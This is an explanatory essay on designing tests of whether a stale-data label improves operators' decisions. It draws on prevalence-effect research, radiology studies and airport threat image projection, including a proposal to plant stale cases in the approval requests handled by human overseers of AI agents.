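Asking each pilot to judge more cases helps less than it might seem. A pilot who overlooks the label in one case will probably overlook it in the next, so the second decision adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of decisions by

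1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is how strongly one person's decisions resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical decisions. If each pilot judges 20 stale cases and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The test then needs about 466 decisions per group, or 24 pilots. Five pilots would also produce 100 decisions, but these would be worth only about 21 independent ones.

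More cases per pilot cannot fully make up for a shortage of pilots. If the correlation between decisions by the same pilot (ρ) is 0.2, any number of decisions by one pilot provides no more information than five independent decisions, so the test needs at least 20 pilots per group.

Testing whether time pressure changes the label's effect takes even more people, because the researchers would have to compare the effect under a short deadline with the effect under a long one. If each pilot worked under only one deadline, detecting a 20-point difference between the two effects would take about four times as many decisions in total. Having every pilot work under both deadlines reduces that number.

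### Why rare stale cases get through

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first drew attention to it, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% of the images did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other things. The largest shifts in how much evidence people needed tended to come from small studies, so the average may be exaggerated. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because most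 of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

Experts, too, can miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. They also raised more false alarms, 27% compared with 20%, although that difference could be due to chance.

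Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The rates also give a d′ of about 1.4 in routine work and 1.8 in the session, so in routine work the radiologists may have been less able to distinguish cancers from normal cases, as well as more reluctant to report a cancer.

These studies are about searching images, and none tested stale data. But if operators respond the same way, a laboratory test with many stale cases will overstate how well a label works. With a d′ of 1.53 and a neutral criterion (c = 0), operators would reject 78% of stale cases. If c rose to 0.8 once stale cases became rare, they would reject only 49%, even though they could distinguish stale data from fresh equally well.

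### Planting cases in real work

Airports already test staff on rare events during ordinary shifts. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added one. If it did, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. The system records each added threat as found or missed.

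In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. About 100 planted threats per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. That is adequate for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted threats per officer.

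Officers' scores on the planted images also predicted how well they found real objects. When the airport sent testers through security with hidden weapons and imitation threats, an officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching them. But officers found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled objects, so the scores are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

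A similar system could plant stale data in approval requests to overseers of AI agents. If an overseer handles 320 requests a shift and 2% are planted, it would take about 16 shifts to present 100 planted cases. The software must prevent an approval of a planted case from taking effect, and it should stop planting cases during an emergency. Planting false aircraft on a live air traffic display would be too dangerous at any time, so controllers need to be tested in a simulator.

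Flaws in a planted case can reveal that it was planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues found visible flaws, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the rest of the tray's contents, in about one planted image in six. Officers found the badly aligned threats more easily, but the effect on the overall score was small. Without those flaws, officers at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. Planted stale records could have similar flaws, such as time stamps that always end in a round number.

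Staff may also memorize the planted cases. Scores rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. As most scores approached the maximum, officers became harder to tell apart, and the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189.

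Feedback can also give false reassurance. When the system reports that it planted no test item in a bag, an officer may assume that the bag is safe. An overseer who questions a request and learns that it is not a test could assume that the data behind it are sound. The message should state only that the request is real and still needs checking.

The airport's records also lacked usable data on false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′. A system that plants stale cases should also plant fresh ones, or record how often operators reject requests whose data turn out to be current. Otherwise, a manager could reward operators for rejecting everything.

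Planted cases might improve detection as well as measure it, because they make stale data less rare. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, students found more rare letters when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained one. The benefit did not extend to a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. If all the planted cases involve a usage log that has stopped, overseers may get better at noticing stopped logs but not outdated ownership records.

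The gain may also come partly from readers being more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared single readers who saw many planted targets with pairs of readers who saw none. In their more realistic experiment, planting targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from non-targets. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their students made hardly any to begin with.

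### Testing again after weeks of use

Operators may heed a label on the first day but ignore it a month later, once they have found that it rarely changes what they should do. The pilots in the NASA simulator forgot about the radar delay within an hour.

Training just before a test can make it harder to tell whether the display changes decisions. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials. An operator who has just practised on mostly stale cases may do well on an immediate test, then return to old habits before the end of the shift.

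Telling operators how rarely data are stale does not replace having them work with stale data at that frequency. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations people form from experience affect their searches differently from expectations based on instructions. It adds that researchers know little about how such expectations work when people must be both fast and accurate under stress. Operators with a deadline usually work under these conditions.

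The designer should repeat the test after perhaps six weeks and again after six months, using new cases with the normal share of stale data. If the organisation introduces the label in one team at a time, the teams still waiting for it can serve as a comparison. Without them, a change in workload or staff could look like an effect of the label.

If operators reject fewer stale cases in the later test, d′ and c help to explain why. If d′ is unchanged and c has risen, operators can still recognise stale data but have stopped expecting it, and planting more stale cases may help. If d′ has fallen, operators have probably stopped reading the label or started misreading it, and the designer should change the display or have the software refresh the data automatically.
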